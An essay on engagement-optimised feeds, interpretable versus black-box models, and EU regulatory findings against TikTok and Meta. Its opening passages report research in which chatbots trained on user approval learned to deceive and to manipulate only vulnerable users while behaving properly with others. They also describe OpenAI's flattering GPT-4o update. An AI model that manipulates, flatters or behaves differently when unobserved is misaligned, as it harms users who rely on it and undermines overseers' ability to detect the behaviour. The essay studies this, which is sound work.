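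This happened even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful, probably because an audience that can't check a claim rewards the more attractive version, and the training signal doesn't measure truth. The increases are relative, so the largest could mean a rise from 1% of posts to 2.9% or from 20% to 58%. Simulated audiences may also be easier to fool than real customers, who can return a product and leave a bad review.

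Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval, such as a thumbs-up, from individual simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

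A model trained to win users' approval can score higher by manipulating only those who are vulnerable. Suppose honest answers win approval from 70% of all users, while manipulative ones win it from 95% of vulnerable users and 40% of the rest. If 2% of users are vulnerable, manipulating everyone would lower approval to about 41%, but manipulating only the vulnerable would raise it from 70% to 70.5%. Training can pick up a small but consistent gain. To target these users, the model needs only some sign in the conversation that distinguishes them, not a theory of vulnerability. An inspector who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

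Williams and Carroll also tried adding safety training and filtering out bad answers with another language model. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

OpenAI has described a milder case with real users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. In May 2025 it reported that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the people who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and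 released the update anyway.

This shows that the problem also occurs outside simulations, although OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also shows a weakness of A/B tests. Users preferred the flattering model in the short term, so the flattery looked like an improvement in an experiment that measured their approval.

### Compulsive use

Higher engagement may mean that a feed has become more useful or that people find it harder to stop, as in the two-selves model. Measuring compulsive use requires evidence that people use a service more than they would choose to, or that their past use causes them to use it more later. Evidence that past use has this effect would show a system changing what people want.

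The best evidence comes from experiments that change how much people use social media. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some smartphone users to cut back. These users still used social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Others received a tool for limiting their own future screen time, and their use fell substantially. This suggests a lack of self-control, since people with perfect self-control would not need the tool. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The experiment is stronger evidence that these problems exist than it is for the 31% figure, which depends on the model's assumptions.

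People who stop using Facebook or Instagram for an experiment benefit slightly on average. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues reported that people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections were somewhat happier and less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. They also used Facebook less afterwards. A larger experiment in 2020, which Iyer describes, involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks before that year's US election. Its researchers later reported that an index of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

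We can learn little about ranking models in particular from these experiments, because someone who deactivates Facebook also loses messages, groups, notifications and contact with friends, and any of these could cause the habit or the change in mood. The chronological feeds tested in 2020 isolated the effect of ranking better. People spent less time on them, but that could be because the posts were less interesting. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, turning on X's algorithm increased engagement but had no significant effect on well-being.

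Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If deactivation greatly helped 2% of users and did nothing for the rest, the average benefit would be small. The participants were adults who agreed to take part, so the results may not apply to teenagers or to people who wouldn't give up an app even for money. Much of the research on heavy use compares heavy users of social media with other people, but unhappiness may lead people to use their phones more. Lawsuits over teenagers' mental health have brought the question to court, but a verdict or settlement can't provide the missing estimate of how much of the harm comes from ranking.

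## What does an accurate model leave unexplained, and can the explanation be recovered?

Suppose the boot shop runs a new advertisement, a photograph of a hiker crossing a stream above the words "Dry feet, guaranteed", and its model correctly forecasts a click-through rate of 3%. The owner still doesn't know whether people are responding to the stream, the hiker or the guarantee. The same words may also work on a poster or in summer if people are responding to the guarantee, but may not if they are responding to the stream. The shop may also want to try something that isn't in its log, such as a joke. The model can forecast clicks on a joke only by treating it like earlier advertisements, and its past accuracy doesn't show that those advertisements are the right comparison.

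Liang (2025) argues in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that accurate models without a theory can help researchers find explanations, first by showing how much there is to explain.

### How much a theory captures

A theory can predict badly because it is wrong, or because the recorded facts don't determine what people do. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, separate the two with a measure called completeness:

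completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

A theory that does no better than the naive guess scores 0%, and one that makes every improvement the recorded facts allow scores 100%.

In one of their examples, 179 students in Zurich stated what 50 gambles were worth to them. The naive guess is each gamble's average payout. To estimate the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table, which predicts the average valuation that other people gave the same gamble. They compared both with prospect theory, the theory that allows for distorted probabilities and a different treatment of losses:

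| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Prospect theory | 68.43 | 92% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes only about a third of the naive guess's error, but no formula based only on prizes and probabilities could remove most of the rest, because people value the same gamble differently. Recording more about each person is therefore a better way to improve forecasts than adjusting the formula.

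Another example gave the opposite result. People tried to invent eight coin tosses that would look random, and the researchers predicted the eighth toss from the first seven. A leading theory holds that people expect a run of heads to give way to tails. Predictions based on this theory reduced the error from 0.25 to 0.2492, while a lookup table reduced it to 0.2441, so the theory was only 14% complete. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), shows that a table using only the number of heads in the first seven tosses was 59% complete. The invented sequences therefore contained a simple regularity, though the table doesn't explain it.

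A lookup table needs many observations of each case, but an advertising log rarely contains the same case twice. Researchers can use the best available black box as the benchmark instead. Suppose an advertising model has a normalised entropy of 0.90 and a theory of clicking has one of 0.95. Always predicting the base rate gives a normalised entropy of 1, so the theory is (1 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.90) = 50% complete. This is an upper limit, because a better black box might exist.

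### What else makes a model useful

A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything, so Liang recommends also measuring its restrictiveness. Researchers generate random patterns of behaviour, fit the theory to each one, and divide its average error by that of a very simple baseline. A score of 0 means the theory can fit any pattern, and a score of 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the baseline.

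Prospect theory scored only 0.28 on gambles with two prizes. It could have fitted many kinds of behaviour that people don't show, which makes its 92% completeness less impressive. The theory rules out more when gambles have more prizes, so success there would be stronger evidence for it. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) accounts for this concern in the completeness measure by scoring a theory's whole distribution of predictions instead of only the best-fitting one, so a theory scores lower if it gives a lot of weight to predictions that fit badly.

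Liang's other test is portability, or how well a model predicts in a new setting. Prospect theory predicted better than a random forest when the gambles changed.

Suppose the boot shop's owner thinks the guarantee works because people fear wasting money. This theory implies that a guarantee should matter less for cheap socks than for expensive boots, so the opposite result would count against it. The theory also applies to posters as well as web pages. The click model might predict next week's clicks more accurately, but it would have fitted the opposite result for socks just as easily.

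### A theory of risky choice

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues used large experiments and neural networks to look for better theories of how people choose between gambles. Suppose a gamble pays each prize zᵢ with probability pᵢ. Expected utility theory and prospect theory value it as follows:

expected utility = Σ pᵢ u(zᵢ)

prospect theory = Σ π(pᵢ) u(zᵢ)

The function u gives the value of a prize, and π adjusts its probability, because people may treat a 1% chance, for example, as if it were larger. Economists normally choose a formula for each function, such as u(z) = zᵃ. If the theory then predicts badly, they can't tell whether the theory or the formula is wrong. Peterson and colleagues instead used neural networks to learn the shapes of u and π while keeping the structure of each theory.

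According to Liang, the network with prospect theory's structure was slightly more accurate than the one with expected utility's, and it also beat the usual formulas for prospect theory. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, who all worked on the study, write in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that the search continued beyond both theories. A version of prospect theory in which people's aversion to losses and distortion of probabilities depend on the context did as well as a network with no theory built in.

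This result gives psychologists a direction for research, since it suggests that people don't have a single fixed attitude to risk. But saying that the attitude depends on context is only the beginning of an explanation until someone can say which contexts change it, and why.

Theory can also make up for a shortage of data. Reichman and colleagues point out that a network with the right theory built in needs fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. In an earlier study of choices between gambles, described by Liang, Ori Plonsky and colleagues first gave their algorithms only the prizes and probabilities. Adding basic comparisons, such as the difference in average payout, cut the squared error by more than 70%. Adding features drawn from psychology, such as measures of regret, cut the remaining error by 37%. With unlimited data, the algorithms could have learned these features from the prizes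 and probabilities.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build a single model of human behaviour across many kinds of psychology experiment. Their model, Centaur, is the language model Llama 3.1 70B with further training on Psych-101, a large collection of experimental data.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines its results on the two-step task, in which a person's first choice usually leads to one particular second choice but occasionally to a different one, and the second choice may bring a reward. Some people repeat whatever first choice came before a reward. Others do so only if they reached the reward by the usual route, and otherwise switch.

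Centaur predicts people's choices in this task with an average log loss of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. This means it typically assigns a probability of about 60% to the option a person chose, compared with 50% for guessing. When Centaur does the task itself, without a record of human choices to follow, its runs fall into the same two clusters of strategies as people's, with a similar share in between. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* concludes that Centaur reproduces the structure of people's imperfect behaviour.

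*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that none of this makes Centaur a model of cognition, because it offers no mechanism for how people make choices. The critics call it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They add that the same approach would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that no human produced. They anticipate the reply that predicting human behaviour without having to specify a mechanism is an achievement.

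The reply is fair about prediction, and the two-step result is more impressive than accurately predicting someone's next choice. But the critics' second point is that Centaur has low restrictiveness. If it would have fitted any behaviour equally well, its success is weak evidence about why people behave as they do. Liang raises a related doubt about using language models in place of human participants. A theory's predictions have to follow from its assumptions, whereas a language model's behaviour in one experiment needn't constrain its behaviour in the next.

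Centaur could still be useful to psychologists as a benchmark for measuring how complete their theories are.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

It is hard to tell whether Centaur has learned anything about how people think, because psychologists have no agreed theory to compare it with. Physicists do have such a theory for the motion of planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position, using ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. In solar systems it had not seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet does not move.

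Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately in the seventeenth century, by describing them as ellipses, but he couldn't explain why planets follow ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between two bodies that depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law also applies to problems other than orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their model had learned anything like it. Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines how a model generalises from a few examples of something new:

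1. In Newton's theory, a planet's motion depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers invent a quantity that depends only on the state.
2. They calculate this quantity for 100 examples and train the model a little further to predict it.
3. They record what the model then predicts for other orbits.
4. They repeat this with 100 different sets of examples. A model that relies on the state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states and different answers for orbits in different states.

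The orbit model often did the reverse. The researchers trained it to predict force by giving it the correct force at 1% of the points in our solar system, but its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on forces in thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the equation that best described its predictions. Five samples produced five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method with direct access to the state led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

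The researchers also gave a smaller version of the test to three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mostly did badly. Those models date from 2025 and are far behind today's best, so the result may no longer hold.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a model may learn only enough to make its predictions, instead of a theory. Models trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal moves. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places and still got the set of legal moves right. Similarly, a click model can predict accurately without distinguishing two people who have different motives but the same chance of clicking.

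Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues represented positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates directly, and added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and checked how well a linear formula could read the force or the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal numbers. A score of 1 is perfect:

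| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given two past positions represented forces, as Newton did. The network given 100 fitted an ellipse to the path so far and continued the curve, as Kepler might have. The longer history made its predictions more accurate by reducing its sensitivity to noise. An engineer who chose between the two networks on accuracy alone would therefore have discarded the one closer to Newton's theory.

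This partly answers the original finding by showing that a general-purpose network can represent forces under the right conditions. But Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving every planet the same central mass to orbit, and they looked inside the network instead of repeating the test on new tasks. They also relied on known physics. They tried two positions because Newton's law needs only two, and they looked for forces because they already knew that forces matter. Someone studying why people click would not know in advance how many inputs to try or what to look for in the network.

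### From predictions to hypotheses

An accurate model can help people think of explanations that nobody has yet proposed. Liang describes a method that Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2024 and applied to judges' decisions about whether to hold defendants before trial:

1. They train a model to predict from a defendant's police photograph whether the judge will detain that person.
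2. A second program produces artificial faces that change smoothly from a low predicted chance of detention to a high one. It alters only the features that affect the prediction.
3. People look at pairs of these faces and describe how they differ, which gives the feature a name.
4. The program makes new pairs that don't differ in the named feature but still differ in the prediction, and people describe those.

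The artificial pairs isolate what the model uses. Photographs of two real defendants differ in so many ways that people would struggle to tell which differences the model uses. Comparing the artificial pairs led to two hypotheses, that judges are more likely to release defendants who look "well-groomed" and defendants who look "heavy-faced".

These features may not themselves influence judges, since well-groomed defendants might also have better lawyers. Testing the hypothesis would require changing the defendant's appearance and nothing else. That is difficult in a courtroom, but the boot shop could run a similar test in an afternoon by running two versions of an advertisement that differ only in the feature and making sure both reach the same kinds of people.

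### Reasons for clicking on a headline

A method by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, which Liang also describes, uses a language model instead of people to name the features. The researchers train a network called a sparse autoencoder to convert each headline's embedding into a list in which only a few entries are active, and then to rebuild the embedding from that list. Because so few entries can be active at once, each tends to stand for one recognisable pattern.

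The researchers then pick out the entries that best predict clicks. For each one, they show a language model some headlines in which the entry is strongly active and others in which it isn't, and ask it to describe the difference briefly. One resulting hypothesis is that headlines about surprise get more clicks. When they applied the method to political speeches, they found that those mentioning illegal immigration were more likely to come from Republicans. Liang calls such findings more intuitive than surprising, and sees their main value in making the search for hypotheses systematic.

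A label such as "surprise" still needs testing, because it may misname the pattern. Suppose a newspaper changes "Town opens new library" to "What builders found under the new library", and clicks rise. Readers may like surprises, or they may click because the headline withholds the answer. The newspaper could separate the two by also testing "Builders find Roman coins under new library", which is surprising but withholds much less. If the third headline did as well as the second, surprise would be the better explanation. If it did no better than the first, that would suggest readers were clicking to find out the answer, and they may resent this afterwards.

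### Learning from a theory's mistakes

Researchers have also improved existing theories by studying the cases where a black box is right and the theory is wrong. Liang and Drew Fudenberg did this with games in which two people each choose an action without knowing the other's choice. A standard theory assumes that players treat all of their opponent's actions as equally likely and choose the action that pays most on average. A machine-learning model predicted people's choices better. In the games that only the model predicted correctly, Fudenberg and Liang saw that the players were avoiding risk.

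For example, suppose one action pays 100, 100 or 0, depending on what the opponent does, and another always pays 60. The risky action pays 66.7 on average, so the standard theory predicts people will choose it. Now suppose a payoff is worth its square root to the player. The risky action is then worth (10 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 6.7 and the safe one 7.7, so the revised theory predicts people will choose the safe one. With this one change, the theory predicted the existing data as well as the black box did, and it continued to predict well in new games.

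Takeshi Hirasawa and colleagues had a similar success with a game that people played repeatedly. The existing theory was only about 30% complete. By looking at the most important inputs in their machine-learning models, they found that players were mentally sorting the actions into two classes and avoiding repetition within each class. A theory that included this habit predicted as well as the best of those models.

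A program can also search for a theory's mistakes directly. Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan wrote one that looks for small changes to a gamble that barely affect a theory's prediction but greatly affect what people choose. Applied to expected utility theory, it rediscovered the Allais paradox, a case in which people's choices contradict the theory. It also found contradictions that nobody had documented, and Mullainathan and Rambachan confirmed in experiments that people behave as the program predicted.

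### How much can be recovered?

In the two studies of games, researchers recovered essentially all of the black box's measured advantage and could state each finding in a sentence. In the study of risky choice, they matched the black box but explained less, because they still had to say how context changes people's attitudes. All three problems were small, with few inputs and an existing theory to extend. An advertising model, by contrast, uses thousands of past actions per person, and there is no comparable theory of clicking to start from.

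Liang gives no such figure for the photographs or the headlines, so it isn't clear how much of those models' accuracy the named features account for. Researchers could find out by fitting a simple model that uses only those features. For instance, Meta's reward model for advertising text picked the more-clicked text in about 57% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model using only surprise and a few other named features picked it in 54%, those features would account for four-sevenths of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

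In some cases, the explanation may be too hard to compute even though prediction is easy. Reichman and colleagues give the example of someone who buys a car if it has enough of the features that matter to them, such as being electric or costing less than a certain amount. Explaining the choices means finding which features matter. With 30 features there are about a billion possible answers, and the general problem belongs to a class for which no fast method is known. But if the features can have any weights, instead of only 0 or 1, a standard method quickly finds weights that predict the choices. These weights may be fractions spread over all 30 features, which wouldn't reveal the person's simple rule. The result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that most explanations are too hard to compute. A computer could try every combination of 30 features, though not of several hundred.

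## Does predictive success justify a system nobody can explain?

Researchers have derived explanations from accurate models mainly on small problems. A hospital, court or advertising platform that wants a large network's accuracy usually has to accept an opaque system, one whose individual outputs nobody can trace to understandable reasons. Most philosophical debate about such systems concerns medicine and criminal justice, where a single error can do great harm. Each error in advertising or content feeds is trivial, but one system acts on billions of people.

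### The case for tested accuracy

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood in people with bipolar disorder. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) uses both drugs to argue that medicine has never depended on explanations. Doctors trust a drug because trials show that it works. London thinks they should judge diagnostic programs the same way, and that choosing a less accurate program because it is easier to explain could harm patients.

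A plausible explanation can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. Of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so the researchers discovered the error only by counting deaths.

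People's decisions are often opaque too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had mattered. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold programs to a standard that people don't meet. They think a program should give the kind of reasons people give one another, such as that an applicant's income is too low for the loan, and shouldn't have to explain its internal arithmetic.

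*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, 2022) discusses a difference of scale that this comparison leaves out. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same program, the chance is 20%.

In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) doubts that opacity is the real problem. "Interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as a justification for relying on a system or an assurance that it doesn't discriminate. They may be able to get these more directly. For example, an investigator who wants to know whether a lending program treats women unfairly can submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex.

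All these arguments depend on the test measuring the right outcome. If the heart trial had counted irregular heartbeats instead of deaths, the drugs would have looked successful. Platforms' A/B tests mostly measure clicks, conversions and viewing time, which may be no better a guide to users' welfare than irregular heartbeats were to survival.

### Models that people can follow

High accuracy on past cases can hide a dangerous mistake. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler program that produced readable rules had learned from the same data that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Sending them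 home would have removed the care that kept their death rate low.

The network had probably learned the same pattern. Rich Caruana, who had trained it, recounts the case with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they decided not to use the network on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that predicted pneumonia deaths about as well as a random forest.

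Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this result is typical. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests, a carefully built interpretable model often matches a black box. Rudin's main example predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
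- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The defendant has more than three previous offences.

On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in US courts that may draw on more than 130 facts about a person. Anyone can see that the rules count against young men, and can object.

Some companies keep the black box and add a second program to explain its outputs. Rudin objects that if the second program always matched the first, nobody would need the first. If it matches only 90% of the time, users can't trust its explanations in the other 10% of cases, and they don't know which cases those are.

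Breiman distrusted explanations drawn from models because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Rudin infers from the same fact that at least one of the accurate models is probably simple.

The Fragile Families Challenge supports Rudin's claim, since a model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. In Breiman's letter-recognition test, however, the readable tree made more than three times as many errors as the random forest. But Rudin's claim is mainly about data with meaningful inputs, and pixels aren't meaningful inputs.

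Advertising logs contain some meaningful facts, but also long sequences of actions and embeddings of pictures, and small differences in accuracy are worth a lot of money. Meta treats a 0.02% relative reduction in normalised entropy as significant, so a readable model that was 1% worse on that measure would give up 50 times that amount. A court could accept a loss of that size in return for rules that defendants can challenge. Rudin's argument for readable models, which is limited to high-stakes decisions, is therefore much stronger for courts than for advertising.

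### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) accepts that people often discover that something works before they know why. In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, he calls the missing explanations "intellectual debt". Some of this debt is harmless. For example, someone who enjoys a pizza made from a machine's recipe doesn't need to know why it tastes good. Zittrain worries more about what happens as the debts accumulate and the systems start to affect one another.

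One of his examples is a used book about the genetics of flies, which two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011. One seller kept its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other reset its price each day to 127.059% of the first's. Together, the two rules multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

every day. At that rate, a $50 book would cost $1.7 million, the price at which the biologist Michael Eisen came across it, after about 44 days. Both rules were easy to understand, so the example shows the danger of combining systems more than the danger of opacity. But it would have been much harder to diagnose if the sellers had used opaque models.

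Advertising systems are connected in similar ways, so an error in one part can spread to the others. Meta uses GEM to help train hundreds of smaller models, its ranking models use embeddings from language models, and advertisers adjust their spending based on the results Meta reports.

James Lind's scurvy cure shows how using a remedy without knowing why it works can cause problems later. Heating the lemon juice ruined it. A trial could have revealed this, but without a theory, every change to a remedy needs its own trial. A platform can work this way because it can test a new version on millions of people within days, but a hospital usually can't test changes that quickly or on that many people.

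Zittrain also expects easy answers to draw money and talent away from basic science. The researchers who studied risky choice and strategic games instead used black boxes to improve theories, but they were academics and did not sell advertising.

### Are people owed reasons?

An accurate system might still wrong people by giving them no reasons. In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to explanations because they need to be able to advocate for themselves. Someone who knows how lenders and employers make decisions can work towards a loan or a job and challenge mistakes.

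Opaque systems can meet part of this demand. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed that a lender could tell a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision, such as an extra £2,000 of income. A program can find such a change by varying the application until the output changes. But usually many different changes would have altered the decision, and the lender can choose which to mention.

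Few people need to know why a website showed them boots, but job advertisements matter more. In the Detroit experiment, the advertisements for a patrol officer reached a smaller share of women than those for a domestic violence officer. A woman who never saw the patrol advertisement wouldn't know to ask why, so a right to reasons on request wouldn't help her. To detect the disparity, someone has to compare which advertisements thousands of people saw.

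Platforms explain individual advertisements, but Athanasios Andreou and colleagues (2018) found that Facebook's explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, and the largest must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

### Small errors and large totals

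Advertising looks like an ideal case for London's argument, because errors are cheap and engineers can correct them quickly without knowing why anyone clicked.

However, this covers only the errors the platform counts. Suppose a new ranking model keeps each of a billion daily users on the app one minute longer than they want. Hardly anyone would notice, but together they would lose about 1,900 years every day, and the A/B test would record the extra minutes as a gain.

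Measuring the loss directly is possible but laborious. When people deactivated Facebook or Instagram altogether, their emotional state improved by only about 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations, and a single change in ranking would presumably do much less. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.01² ≈ 157,000

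All of these people would have to answer questions about how they feel. A large platform could run such a survey, but outsiders would find it very difficult; their seven-week experiment on X had 4,965 participants. To meet London's standard, platforms would therefore need more evidence than their usual tests provide, even if nobody has to explain the model.

Testing also raises ethical problems. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg. TikTok had made design changes to stop people from repeatedly seeing harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The control group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. This doesn't show that the changes would have prevented his death. But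 medical trials normally require patients' consent, and an independent committee can often recommend stopping them.

### Opacity and the choice of objective

Explaining a model doesn't correct a bad objective. Suppose a feed can show either a stranger's political rant or a friend's holiday photo, and that two simple formulas predict how a user will respond. Outrage and friend are each 1 if they apply to the post and 0 if they don't:

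seconds of viewing = 10 + 20 × outrage + 5 × friend

rating out of 5 = 3 − outrage + friend

| | Predicted viewing | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's rant | **30 seconds** | 2 |
| Friend's photo | 15 seconds | **4** |

If a user spends longer on a rant but would rate a photo higher, a feed that maximises viewing time will show the rant, even if its formula is simple enough for anyone to follow. An opaque network that accurately predicted ratings would choose the photo. Replacing an opaque model of viewing time with a simple formula would make the feed easier to explain but no better for the user.

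A readable formula makes the problem easier to spot, because an engineer who sees "20 × outrage" may ask whether the company really wants that. People can also find such problems without reading the model. Researchers found the racial bias in the US healthcare algorithm by comparing its scores with measures of patients' health. A full explanation of how the algorithm predicted spending would not have made spending a better measure of need.

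### What X's code reveals

Publishing a system's code reveals less when the system learns its preferences from data. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann makes this point about X's January 2026 release. He says earlier versions of the code directly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. In the new version, any such bias would be in a trained transformer's weights, so nobody could find it by reading the code.

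The older code was also easy to misread. The version Twitter published in 2023 labelled authors as Musk, Democrats or Republicans, but the company said it used these labels only to monitor how changes affected each group. Readers could see the labels but couldn't tell from them alone whether they influenced anyone's feed.

Wiedemann also argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his views into the algorithm, because the model has learned to predict that anger will keep people on the platform. The published code can't confirm this, since X released it without the training data or the final model. Experiments provide better evidence, but the results are mixed. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, while Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder ones.

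In August, X added the weights for different kinds of response, which made its objective much clearer. Readers can now see how much X values a reply, but not which posts its model predicts people will reply to.

### The European Commission's findings

The European Commission has challenged both the objective and the design of feeds. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must assess the risks that their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission issued three preliminary findings in 2026 that bear on recommender systems:

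| Date | Service | Main objection | Change sought in the recommender system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Adapt it |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design | Make it less engagement-oriented |
| 6 November | TikTok's "For You" feed | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos | Give more weight to explicit preferences and stop using viewing time |

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) summarises the February finding, which covered infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications as well as personalised recommendations. The Commission objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Daher's *TikTok to challenge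 “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

In its July finding, the Commission made similar objections to Meta's apps. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) criticised the finding, arguing that the DSA neither prohibits nor defines addictive design, and that a redesign could hurt the creators and advertisers who depend on the platforms. It also thought the Commission should have waited for the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law that would address such features more directly. The lack of a definition does make it hard for a company to know when it has complied. But a feed that is less focused on engagement isn't necessarily less popular, since engagement rose when Meta used survey answers to rank Reels.

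The November finding dealt most directly with the method of prediction. TikTok's system treats repeated viewing of weight-loss videos as a sign of interest and recommends more of them, according to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). This is the inversion problem, because the system infers what people want from what they watch. The Commission also said that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over that choice.

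Officials chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because they thought the harm came from repetition. They examined about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Martin quotes one official as saying that the team "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", which supports Krishnan's view that investigators can judge a system without being able to interpret it. But the officials had TikTok's internal documents and data. Outsiders can't yet check the work, because the officials kept their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. It is also easier to show that a feed repeats a subject than to show that the repetition harms people.

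TikTok's risk assessment shows how a company can measure the wrong thing. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines the 2025 report, in which TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to permitted videos may harm well-being. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of such videos, but it did not disclose in the report how much repetition they allow. It rated the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Isola points out that counting removals does not measure whether someone is still seeing a fifth permitted video on the same subject. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by their effect.

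The Commission's demand that TikTok stop using viewing time might only bar TikTok from trying to maximise it, or it might also bar TikTok from using it to predict other things, such as whether a person would say they were satisfied. People answer so few surveys that platforms have to predict most of the answers from behaviour. Banning viewing time as an input could make those predictions worse, and so make it harder for platforms to follow people's stated preferences.

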